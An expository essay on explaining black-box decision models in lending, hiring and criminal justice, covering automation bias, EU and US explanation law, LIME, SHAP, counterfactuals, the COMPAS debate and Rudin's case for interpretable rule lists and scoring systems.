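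Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this in a hiring experiment, reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 kinds of job, some high-status and some low-status. In each round, participants saw five candidates and picked three to interview. Four were equally qualified men, two White and two Black, Hispanic or Asian. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers indicated race through names and résumé details, such as membership of an ethnic student association.

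Participants believed the recommendations came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them so that they could control how biased the advice was. When there was no advice, or when the advice favoured no race, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, people favoured that race too, and when it recommended candidates of only one race, they followed its preference about 90 percent of the time. The recommendations influenced even some people who rated them as poor or unimportant.

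This is good evidence that biased advice can cause biased choices, because the same people chose evenly without it. It is weaker evidence of how professional recruiters behave, because the participants were online volunteers who would never have to work with the people they picked. The four main candidates were also equally qualified, so following the advice did not mean choosing someone worse. A recruiter might resist more if the system passed over an obviously better candidate.

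However, the equal qualifications make the experiment realistic in one respect. A reviewer who checks shortlists one at a time may approve every one in good faith, because everyone on them is qualified and the bias only shows in the pattern across many shortlists.

The researchers found that taking an implicit association test first helped participants a little. The test measures how quickly people link one group with, say, high-status jobs. Participants who took it became up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

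Deference also distorts the information that managers receive. Suppose a bank's model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers overturn 10 of the wrong refusals. The bank's log will record that staff agreed with the model 99 percent of the time, which a manager could easily take as proof that the refusals are sound, although one in ten was a mistake.

### What lenders in the EU must explain and check

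European law entitles refused applicants to some of the information they lack. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision with serious effects. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually also contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

For several years it was unclear whether the EU's rules on automated decisions covered credit scores. The agency that calculated a score could argue that the bank made the decision, and the bank could argue that one of its employees did. On 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The agency therefore can't avoid responsibility just because the lender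 issues the final decision.

An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025, the court went further and ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

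The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds duties specific to lenders. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. Whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess whether someone can repay, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give their own view, and have a person review the decision. These rights apply even if the decision isn't fully automated, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. However, the person reviewing the decision may also defer to the model.

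These rights apply only when an individual asks, and the answer concerns only that person's case. The duty to look for patterns comes mainly from banking supervision. Under European Banking Authority guidelines, which have applied since 30 June 2021, banks that use automated credit models should have procedures for detecting and preventing bias, and should regularly assess the quality of the outputs. The AI Act will add stricter requirements for data and human oversight, including measures to make reviewers aware of automation bias, but the EU has postponed these requirements for credit scoring to December 2027.

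### What lenders in the US must explain and check

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in force since March 1977, a lender that turns someone down must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. However complicated the lender's model is, the reasons must be ones it actually used, and saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough.

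The reasons can be very short, however. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too long or too short. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets them dispute mistakes in it. Since July 2011, lenders have also had to disclose any credit score they used in the refusal, with the main factors that lowered it. These disclosures help people find a wrong entry in their own file, which prisoners with a COMPAS score could not easily do, but they don't show how the lender treated anyone else. Neither the American nor the European rules require lenders to use a model that people can read when one would perform equally well, a requirement Rudin has proposed.

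Checking for bias is harder for American lenders because federal regulation forbids them to ask applicants about their race, except for mortgages and in a few other cases. A lender that wants to compare refusal rates between racial groups usually has to estimate each applicant's race from surname and address.

The legal pressure to make that comparison has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from the regulation on equal credit. Treating applicants worse because of their race remains illegal, but a model that is not given race as an input is more likely to harm a group through criteria that look neutral.

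## What explanation tools show and what they miss

A lender that uses a black-box model in refusing a loan must still give the applicant reasons, which it can get from a post hoc explanation. The main explanation tools calculate different things, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

### A simple model fitted around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one case. For the woman whose score was 0.18, the bank would take these steps:

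1. Make many copies of her application and change the numbers in each at random, such as a slightly higher income or one fewer missed payment.
2. Run every copy through the black box and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that resemble her real application most closely.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, that comes as close as possible to the recorded scores.

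In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients $\beta$ that make this sum small:

$$\sum_i w_i\Big(f(z_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2$$

Here $f(z_i)$ is the black box's score for copy $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ in that copy, and $w_i$ is the copy's weight. Each coefficient is a slope. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) calculates an input's contribution by multiplying its slope by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the slope is 0.03 per missed payment, and the woman has missed three payments while the average borrower has missed one, her missed payments contribute 0.06.

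The answer depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the black box's score falls sharply at an income of \$30,000 and the woman earns \$29,000. Copies within \$500 of her income show no effect of income, copies within \$2,000 show a strong one, and copies within \$20,000 show a weak one. Some copies will also describe impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with a 15-year credit history, and the black box will score them even though its training data included no one like them.

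### Sharing credit among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A tool called SHAP uses them to divide a model's score among its inputs. Take a model with only two inputs, and suppose that equal numbers of applicants fall into each of these four cells:

| | Long credit history | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.02 | 0.08 |
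| Missed payment | 0.04 | 0.18 |

The woman, who has a missed payment and a short history, scores 0.18, which is 0.10 above the average of 0.08. The method divides this difference among her inputs by revealing them one at a time and measuring how the expected score changes. The average score is 0.11 among people with a missed payment and 0.13 among people with a short history.

- If the missed payment comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.08 to 0.11, and the short history then raises it to 0.18. That gives 0.03 and 0.07.
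- If the short history comes first, it raises the expected score from 0.08 to 0.13, and the missed payment then raises it to 0.18. That gives 0.05 for each.

Averaging over the two orders gives 0.04 for the missed payment and 0.06 for the short history, which add up to 0.10. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the general formula for input $j$ out of $n$:

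$$\phi_j=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\right]$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other inputs, and $v(S)$ is the expected score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. With 130 inputs there are more than $10^{38}$ such sets, so software has to approximate the sum.

Because the two inputs act together, the woman would have scored 0.08 without the missed payment, as the table shows. She could easily misread the result and think she would have scored 0.14.

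### Heat maps

One way to make a heat map is to work out how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A refinement called SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image.

In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces nearly the same saliency map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute", so the map does not explain why the network chose one answer over the other. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct answer. That map looks sensible because it covers the dog, but the map for the wrong answer covers it too.

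### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. In the table above, removing the woman's missed payment lowers her score to 0.08, below the bank's threshold of about 0.14. The bank can confirm this by running the altered application through the model. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. A longer credit history would also have got the woman her loan, with a score of 0.04. If the model also used her district, the bank could truthfully tell her about the missed payment without mentioning the district.

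An auditor can use the same method to look for an applicant whose decision changes when only a protected attribute changes. *ReasonX* (2026) supports this search and relates it to direct discrimination, which in European law means treating people differently because of the attribute. The search does not cover proxy variables or indirect discrimination, so a model that used district in place of ethnicity would pass.

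### Four tools, one patient

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, show that explanation tools can disagree about the same prediction. They applied four methods to a neural network's prediction of diabetes for one patient. A gradient-based method, which applies the pixel-by-pixel calculation used on images to a table of data, ranked a measure of family history first. SHAP ranked blood glucose first and counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while LIME and the integrated gradients method counted body mass index as evidence for diabetes.

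A doctor who saw all four explanations would not know which to believe, and would not even know they disagreed if shown only one. Researchers often haven't tested explanation methods carefully. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers proposing new methods, a third of which evaluated them only by anecdote.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Because an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the black box unnecessary, Rudin concludes bluntly: "Explanations must be wrong."

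This is a good argument against using a second model as a full substitute for the first, but it does not show that imperfect explanations are useless. It also does not apply to every kind of explanation. The counterfactual about the missed payment, for example, is exactly true of the black box but could not replace it, because it covers only one applicant and one change.

How much an error matters also depends on how the explanation is used. An auditor looking for places to investigate can tolerate an explanation that is wrong in one case in ten, because the auditor can test each lead on the model itself. That error rate is too high for a bank applicant who is entitled to the actual reason for her refusal. The bank can at least check whether the explanation and the black box give the same decision in her case, and withhold the explanation if they do not.

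That check does not show whether they reached the decision for the same reason. Rudin also makes this point, which is the stronger part of her case. Suppose a model flags anyone with three or more convictions as likely to reoffend, and someone explains it with the rule "flagged for belonging to the first group".

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged by the model | 450 | 50 |
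| Flagged according to the explanation | 500 | 0 |
| Cases where the two agree | 450 | 450 |

The explanation agrees with the model in 900 of 1,000 cases, a fidelity of 90 percent, but it attributes the decisions to a person's group, which the model never uses. An investigator with access to the model could refute the explanation by changing only a person's group and seeing that the decision stays the same. The 100 disagreements are also evidence against it, since in every one the model's decision matched the person's convictions rather than their group.

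A discriminatory model could produce the same numbers. If the model actually flagged everyone in the first group and nobody else, the explanation "flagged for three or more convictions" would also agree with it in 900 cases. A bank or court that checked only fidelity would accept this respectable-sounding explanation and miss the discrimination.

Even Shapley values can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. For a flagged member of the first group, the expected chance of a flag is 0.5 before anything is known, 0.9 once the group is known, and 1 once the convictions are known. The formula then gives the group 0.2 and the convictions 0.3. Another version fills in unknown inputs at random, ignoring correlations between them, and gives the group nothing and the convictions 0.5. Selbæk and Hammer compared two versions of SHAP that differ in roughly this way and found that predictions rebuilt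 from them were about equally accurate. Anyone checking whether a model uses race therefore has to know which version produced the numbers.

The explanation in the table still accurately describes a pattern. The model flags 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, which may matter legally whatever inputs it uses. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

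### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it investigated COMPAS, a secret score for the risk of reoffending. Its reporters did not have the formula, so they fitted a statistical model to the scores. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than White defendants to get a higher score, after adjustment for prior crimes, future reoffending, age and gender. For the violent crime score, the figure was 77 percent. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* said this test had "isolated the effect of race".

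Rudin replies that their model only approximated COMPAS, so its use of race does not show that COMPAS uses race. The approximation was linear, while COMPAS seems to depend on age nonlinearly. An analysis that adjusts for age too crudely can attribute part of age's effect to race. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 6 for people of 26 and 3 for people of 44, but the analysts treat everyone between 25 and 45 alike. If 80 percent of one group in that band are 26 and the rest are 44, and the other group has the reverse proportions, the groups will average 5.4 and 3.6. The analysts will attribute the 1.8-point difference to group membership, although it is due entirely to age.

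A group of criminologists also criticized the investigation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that it had failed to show that COMPAS itself is racially biased. Equivant, which sells COMPAS and so had a financial interest in defending it, made a similar complaint in its *Response to ProPublica*, saying the regressions were badly specified.

ProPublica's best-known finding was that the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for White ones. The reporters got this by comparing scores with later arrests, not from the regression, so it would hold whether COMPAS used race, age or anything else. Northpointe objected that they had ignored the difference in how often the two groups reoffend. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* says the reporters had accounted for that difference statistically.

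Part of the dispute was about whose perspective to use when judging bias. A judge wants to know how many people with a high score will reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a high score anyway. One person ProPublica quoted said the scores might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a mistake in the investigation's data inflated the rate of reoffending but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. The gap in error rates therefore remains after Barenstein's correction and despite Rudin's objection, although it still relies on arrests as a measure of crime. The investigation's claim to have isolated the effect of race does not hold up. Rudin argues only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's links with age and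 criminal history, which outsiders cannot confirm or rule out without the formula.

### Planted shortcuts

COMPAS is a poor test of explanation tools because nobody outside the company knows what the model actually relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by planting shortcuts in the training data themselves. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network trained to estimate bone age could rely on the tag. For other networks, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

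The researchers counted a network as flawed if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to the planted one more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10 percent of the time. They then tried three kinds of explanation on both:

- heat maps, made in four different ways
- concept tests, in which the user names a concept such as "tag" and the software measures how much the network's answer depends on it
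- rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer

When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the heat maps highlighted it. The maps for the hand X-rays scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. But heat maps can also highlight a conspicuous object that the network doesn't rely on. Maps for networks that ignored the tag still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the X-rays, and between 0.73 and 0.81 on the dog photographs.

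The concept tests also detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for them. Neither method reliably detected the blur. When the researchers looked only at images without the planted signal, as someone unaware of it might do, none of the three kinds of explanation clearly revealed the flaw.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

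| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept tests clearly rejected the flawed model. Heat maps and concept tests did make people without a warning somewhat less willing to recommend it. The training images made them as doubtful about the sound model as about the flawed one.

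### Information that people cannot see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the way Adebayo and colleagues had measured success by testing whether the explanations contained evidence of a shortcut even if people could not see it. For each planted signal, they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to identify which kind of network an explanation came from, a task where guessing would be right half the time, and tested it on explanations from 60 networks it had not seen.

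On one set of images, the classifier was right 72 to 83 percent of the time with heat maps and 80 to 89 percent with influential training images. On another set, it identified flawed networks almost perfectly from heat maps, even when the images lacked the planted signal and belonged to a class unrelated to it. A person looking at those heat maps would see nothing odd. Concept-based explanations did worse, at 57 to 74 percent.

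The two papers' findings are compatible. Planting a shortcut in a network changes its explanations, but people do not know how to interpret the changes. The classifier could recognize them because the researchers had trained it on dozens of networks with exactly the same flaw. A hospital that does not suspect a bias has no such collection of networks, so these results are more useful for designing better tools than for finding an unknown bias with the current ones.

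### How much of a black box an explanation conveys

Selbæk and Hammer tested explanations without asking people to read them. If an explanation really describes how a model uses its inputs, they reasoned, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. They turned each explanation into a set of curves, one per input, showing how much each value adds to the score. Then they added up the curves for cases the explanation had not covered. They did this with four types of black box on 13 real datasets. For the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the average AUCs were:

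| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

People can read an additive model because it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. The additive model was slightly less accurate than the black box, and SHAP explanations of the black box conveyed almost as much about the outcomes as the additive model did. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their evidence leans against Rudin's position, because a user can keep the more accurate black box and lose little of what an interpretable model would have shown. They add that a fidelity score cannot settle the debate, which also concerns people's ability to contest decisions.

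These figures measure how well each predictor matches the outcomes, so they may understate the loss for finding hidden bias. The SHAP version accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the black box's own scores and the LIME version for 54 percent, though LIME did much better after rescaling. Curves for single inputs cannot show how inputs act together, so the curve for a district could be flat even if a bank's model treated young and older applicants from there in opposite ways. An additive model would miss this pattern too, but only the black box would use it to make decisions.

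The study also gives a reason to distrust some common measures of explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether each measure gave the original a better score. Two measures that give better scores to explanations concentrated on a few inputs scored the damaged version better about two-thirds of the time.

### Explanations built to hide bias

A dishonest developer can exploit the impossible applicants that LIME and SHAP create. The developer builds a model that applies a discriminatory rule to applications that look real, and a harmless rule based on some other input to those that look like the tool's altered copies. The altered copies mostly trigger the harmless rule, so the tool reports that rule as the explanation.

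Rawal and colleagues reproduced this trick with data on German credit, COMPAS and crime in American communities. Their models decided by sex or race alone, but caused LIME or SHAP to name an irrelevant input instead. The researchers then tested AXE, a method for detecting the deception that uses only real cases. For a given person, AXE takes the input that the explanation ranks as most important, finds the people most similar on that input, and checks whether the model's decisions about them predict its decision about that person. For one credit model, the true explanation scored 1.00 and the false one 0.68.

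AXE rated the true explanation higher in all ten tests. Two older checks, which rely on altered inputs, failed half the time. The tests were easy in one respect, because the models used only the protected attribute. AXE also works only if the records include that attribute, which many American lenders do not have. Because it checks which inputs predict the decisions, it could not distinguish an input the model uses from another that always occurs with it.

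Popoola and Sheppard argue that post hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. In their example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get loans, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. Records cannot establish what caused such differences without further assumptions. This is a reason not to treat a clean explanation as proof of fairness, though an explanation can still expose a bias.

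### Accurate details that mislead

An explanation can also mislead people when everything in it is true. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its 93.7 percent accuracy sounds impressive to someone who doesn't know that predicting a pass for everybody would have been 94.8 percent accurate.

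In one study, 83 people saw a model's predictions for eight candidates. Some saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had made the model. Others also saw accuracy figures, and a third group saw charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates as well. All of this information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

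People shown all the information agreed with the model 83 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent in the other two groups, and they trusted it more than those shown the least. Of the 28 people shown the least, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups, but nobody in any group worked out the rule. The sample was small, and ratings of the model's overall bias did not differ significantly between the groups, but the extra information did not help people find the fault.

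Better-designed explanations can make bias easier to notice. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that charts that explicitly showed how important each input was, through colour or printed numbers, helped people understand a biased model, notice its bias and trust it less. Simpler displays may also work better. In a small study of hate-speech detectors, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that people spotted racial bias more easily when the explanation showed how much each word mattered but not whether it counted for or against the model's decision.

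Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested a display designed to show bias. They had 48 people without legal expertise decide parole cases alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers gave defendants of each race and sex the same criminal histories, so any difference in treatment came from the participants or the advice. With the charts, people's decisions showed significantly less racial and sexual bias than when they decided alone. But the charts improved fairness only marginally over the recommendations by themselves, which were balanced by design. The researchers also generated the bias figures at random, while a real parole board would need someone to measure the model's bias before charting it.

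## Rudin's case for interpretable models

Explanation tools take the black box as given. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions rarely need one. Apart from her objection that explanations cannot be fully faithful, her case rests on four premises:

- With structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a natural meaning (such as income or number of arrests), an interpretable model is usually about as accurate as a black box.
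- People can find its faults more easily.
- People can combine its output more easily with facts that are not in the database.
- Companies make money from secrecy, so they have little reason to give up black boxes of their own accord.

Rudin's case depends most on the claim about accuracy. If interpretable models made many more mistakes, a hospital might reasonably prefer a model that nobody could follow because it saved more patients. Without that difference in accuracy, the hospital gains nothing by using a model that nobody can follow.

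### A penalty for every rule

Rudin does not want experts to write the rules by hand. A computer searches a family of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all rule lists or all decision trees, for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f \text{ misclassifies case } i\right]+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)$$

The first part is the error rate on the $n$ training cases. The size of a rule list is its number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the increase in the error rate that the developer will accept for one fewer rule.

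Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01. A list of three rules that gets 34 percent of cases wrong scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules that gets 32 percent wrong scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the shorter list has the better score even though it makes two more mistakes per 100 cases. The seven extra rules lower the error rate by only 0.02, so the longer list would score better only if $\lambda$ were below 0.02/7, or about 0.003. The developer has to choose $\lambda$, so the method does trade some accuracy for brevity, at least on the training data. On new cases the short list may do just as well, because a long one can fit chance patterns in the training data.

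Finding the best list is hard. With 100 possible conditions, there are 970,200 ordered lists of three and about $6\times10^{19}$ of ten. Older methods such as CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, add whichever condition helps most at each step and never search for the best combination. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm Rudin helped develop, finds the best rule list and proves that no other list beats it. It does this by discarding huge numbers of lists at once. In a rule list, the first rule that applies decides the case, so later rules cannot undo earlier mistakes. If two opening rules already misclassify 36 percent of all cases, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. Once the search finds a list that scores 0.37, it can skip every list that begins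 with those two rules.

### Three rules against COMPAS

On the records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to produce this model of who will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
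4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list has similar false positive and false negative rates to COMPAS on the same data.

| | COMPAS | CORELS rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More than 130 factors, possibly including social and economic ones | Age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Rule | Secret | Printed above |
| Cost | Software licence | Free |
| Output | Score from 1 to 10 | Yes or no |

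Matching COMPAS's accuracy is a modest achievement, since nobody had shown that COMPAS was more accurate than other models. Rudin also cites better evidence from research in which interpretable models predicted many kinds of reoffending about as well as standard machine-learning methods did. However, all these models predict arrests, so their similar accuracy does not show that any of them predicts crime accurately.

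### Faults that a reader can find

Anyone can find an oddity in the rule list by reading it, whereas a similar one in COMPAS could go unnoticed for years. For a woman with three prior offences, the list predicts an arrest if she is 22 and no arrest if she is 19, because rule 1 covers only men and rule 2 starts at age 21. It would be hard to justify treating the 19-year-old as the lower risk. The size penalty may be the cause, since a separate rule for young women would have to reduce the overall error rate by at least $\lambda$, and the data may have included too few of them.

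In another example, *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues, 2025) recalculated the points in a checklist that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals use to judge which patients might fall. The old checklist gave 5 points for a fall in the six months before admission and the new version gave 0, a change that a nurse would probably question.

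One possible reason is that the researchers mostly labelled patients by how much preventive care they received, such as bed alarms or constant observation, because falls are rare and nurses try to prevent them. The model therefore learned which patients nurses protect. Of the 498 hospital stays in which a patient fell, 108 were labelled "low risk".

Rudin's experience with New York's electricity grid suggests that understanding a model can also help people make it more accurate. From 2007 her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using dispatchers' typed notes and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. But the power engineers could understand the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem. These changes improved the predictions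 significantly. A benchmark that fixes the data in advance cannot measure this benefit. The project had no comparison group, though, and the improvement depended on engineers who knew the cables well enough to notice that something was wrong.

### Points, and facts the model lacks

Another kind of interpretable model is the scoring system, which adds or subtracts whole points for a few facts about a case. Doctors use hundreds of them. Criminologists have used them since at least 1928, when Ernest Burgess published one for parole. Anyone who read it could see that it was prejudiced, because it counted being a "ne'er do well" or a recent immigrant against a prisoner.

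A developer can round the weights from a standard statistical model to whole points, but rounding often ruins the model. If three facts each have a weight of 0.4, someone with all three should get 1.2 points but gets 0 after rounding. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, searches for the best whole numbers directly, usually between −10 and 10, with a penalty for every fact it uses. Ten facts allow $21^{10}$, or about 17 trillion, combinations of points, but RiskSLIM can often solve problems with a moderate number of facts in minutes. Rudin's example uses five facts, each adding or subtracting one point, to predict arrest within three years of release.

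In such a system, a total of $s$ points corresponds to a risk of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

so a total of −1 means a risk of 27 percent and one more point raises it to 50 percent. This helps a judge who knows something the model doesn't. If the current crime is unusually serious, the judge can see that the system gives no points for seriousness, and can ask whether it matters as much as, say, another prior arrest. A judge using COMPAS cannot check this, and could count seriousness twice or not at all. The points do not tell the judge how much a serious crime should add, however. That would still be a guess, though a better-informed one.

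Interpretable models have less of an advantage when the new fact corrects one of the model's inputs. If the woman who applied for a loan proves that her missed payment was the bank's mistake, a loan officer with access to the black box can correct the entry and run the model again. Only secrecy would prevent that. A complicated model is a greater obstacle when the data has no column for the new fact, because nobody can tell how much the other inputs already reflect it.

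### From many good models to a simple one

It may seem surprising that three rules can match a far more complicated model. Rudin does not explain this by saying that nature is simple. Her explanation relies on the Rashomon set, whose name comes from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

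$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat{L}(f)\le\hat{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\}$$

where $\hat{L}$ is a model's error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the family, and $\theta$ is the margin. If the best model gets 32 percent of cases wrong and the margin is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model that gets at most 34 percent wrong.

Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains an interpretable model. In a family of 100,000 models, for example, 1 percent might be accurate enough to be in the set. If interpretable models are scattered through the family at random, 459 of them are enough for a 99 percent chance that at least one is accurate, because $1-0.99^{459}\approx0.99$. If only one of the 100,000 models were accurate, the chance that it was among those 459 would be less than half a percent.

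But interpretable models are not scattered at random, and Semenova and colleagues call a similar assumption in their own calculation artificial. A large set of accurate models may therefore not include an interpretable one. Suppose a label is 1 whenever an odd number of ten random yes-or-no inputs are "yes". Countless neural networks with different weights could compute this perfectly, yet any rule that used nine or fewer of the inputs would be right only half the time.

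Semenova and colleagues prove that a large enough cluster of accurate complicated models must include a simple one, provided two extra conditions hold. Small changes to a model must have only a small effect on its error, and every complicated model must have a close neighbour in the simple family. The odd-number rule has no close neighbour among short rule lists, so the proof does not apply to it. The researchers also acknowledge that a developer cannot check whether a simple model will be nearly as accurate as the best complicated one on new cases, because that depends on data nobody has seen.

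Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a reason to expect simple models to do well in areas such as lending and crime. Whether someone defaults on a loan depends partly on chance events, such as losing a job, so even the best possible model makes many mistakes. This randomness, or noise, makes subtle patterns hard to distinguish from accidents. Complicated models therefore do worse on new cases, so developers turn to simpler families of models, in which a larger share are about equally good. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) studies this effect mathematically.

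The argument depends on noise in the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of labels that follow a complicated rule exactly. A black box's outputs are such labels, so a simple model trained to imitate them usually loses accuracy, while one trained on the real, noisy outcomes may not. It can therefore be harder to find a short list of rules that explains a bank's black box than one that predicts loan defaults.

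Developers can look for signs of a large Rashomon set before starting a difficult search. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several different kinds of model, such as neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. This is only a rule of thumb, but it takes little effort.

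A large set of accurate models also gives developers a choice, which Rudin considers an advantage. A bank could pick one that does not use the applicant's district. A less scrupulous bank could pick one that penalises a group, and truthfully say that no other model was more accurate.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that the most accurate models generally had to be complex. Rudin recounts the reply of Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). He said that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs had performed equally well on the test data, and that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman dismissed Hoadley's results as an exception.

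In 2018 FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues won one of the prizes with an additive model that needed no separate explanation, and she reports that black boxes predicted no better on this data. Neither Hoadley nor Rudin was neutral, since Hoadley's employer sold scorecards and Rudin develops interpretable models. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods carefully and competing ones badly, which supporters of either interpretable models or black boxes can do.

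Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, made a larger comparison. They trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 people in an American health survey had ever been told they had had a heart attack. Their main interpretable model was an explainable boosting machine, or EBM, an additive model with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. These are the AUCs for six of the ten models:

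| Model | All 39 inputs | Without two suspect inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.8905 | 0.8395 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

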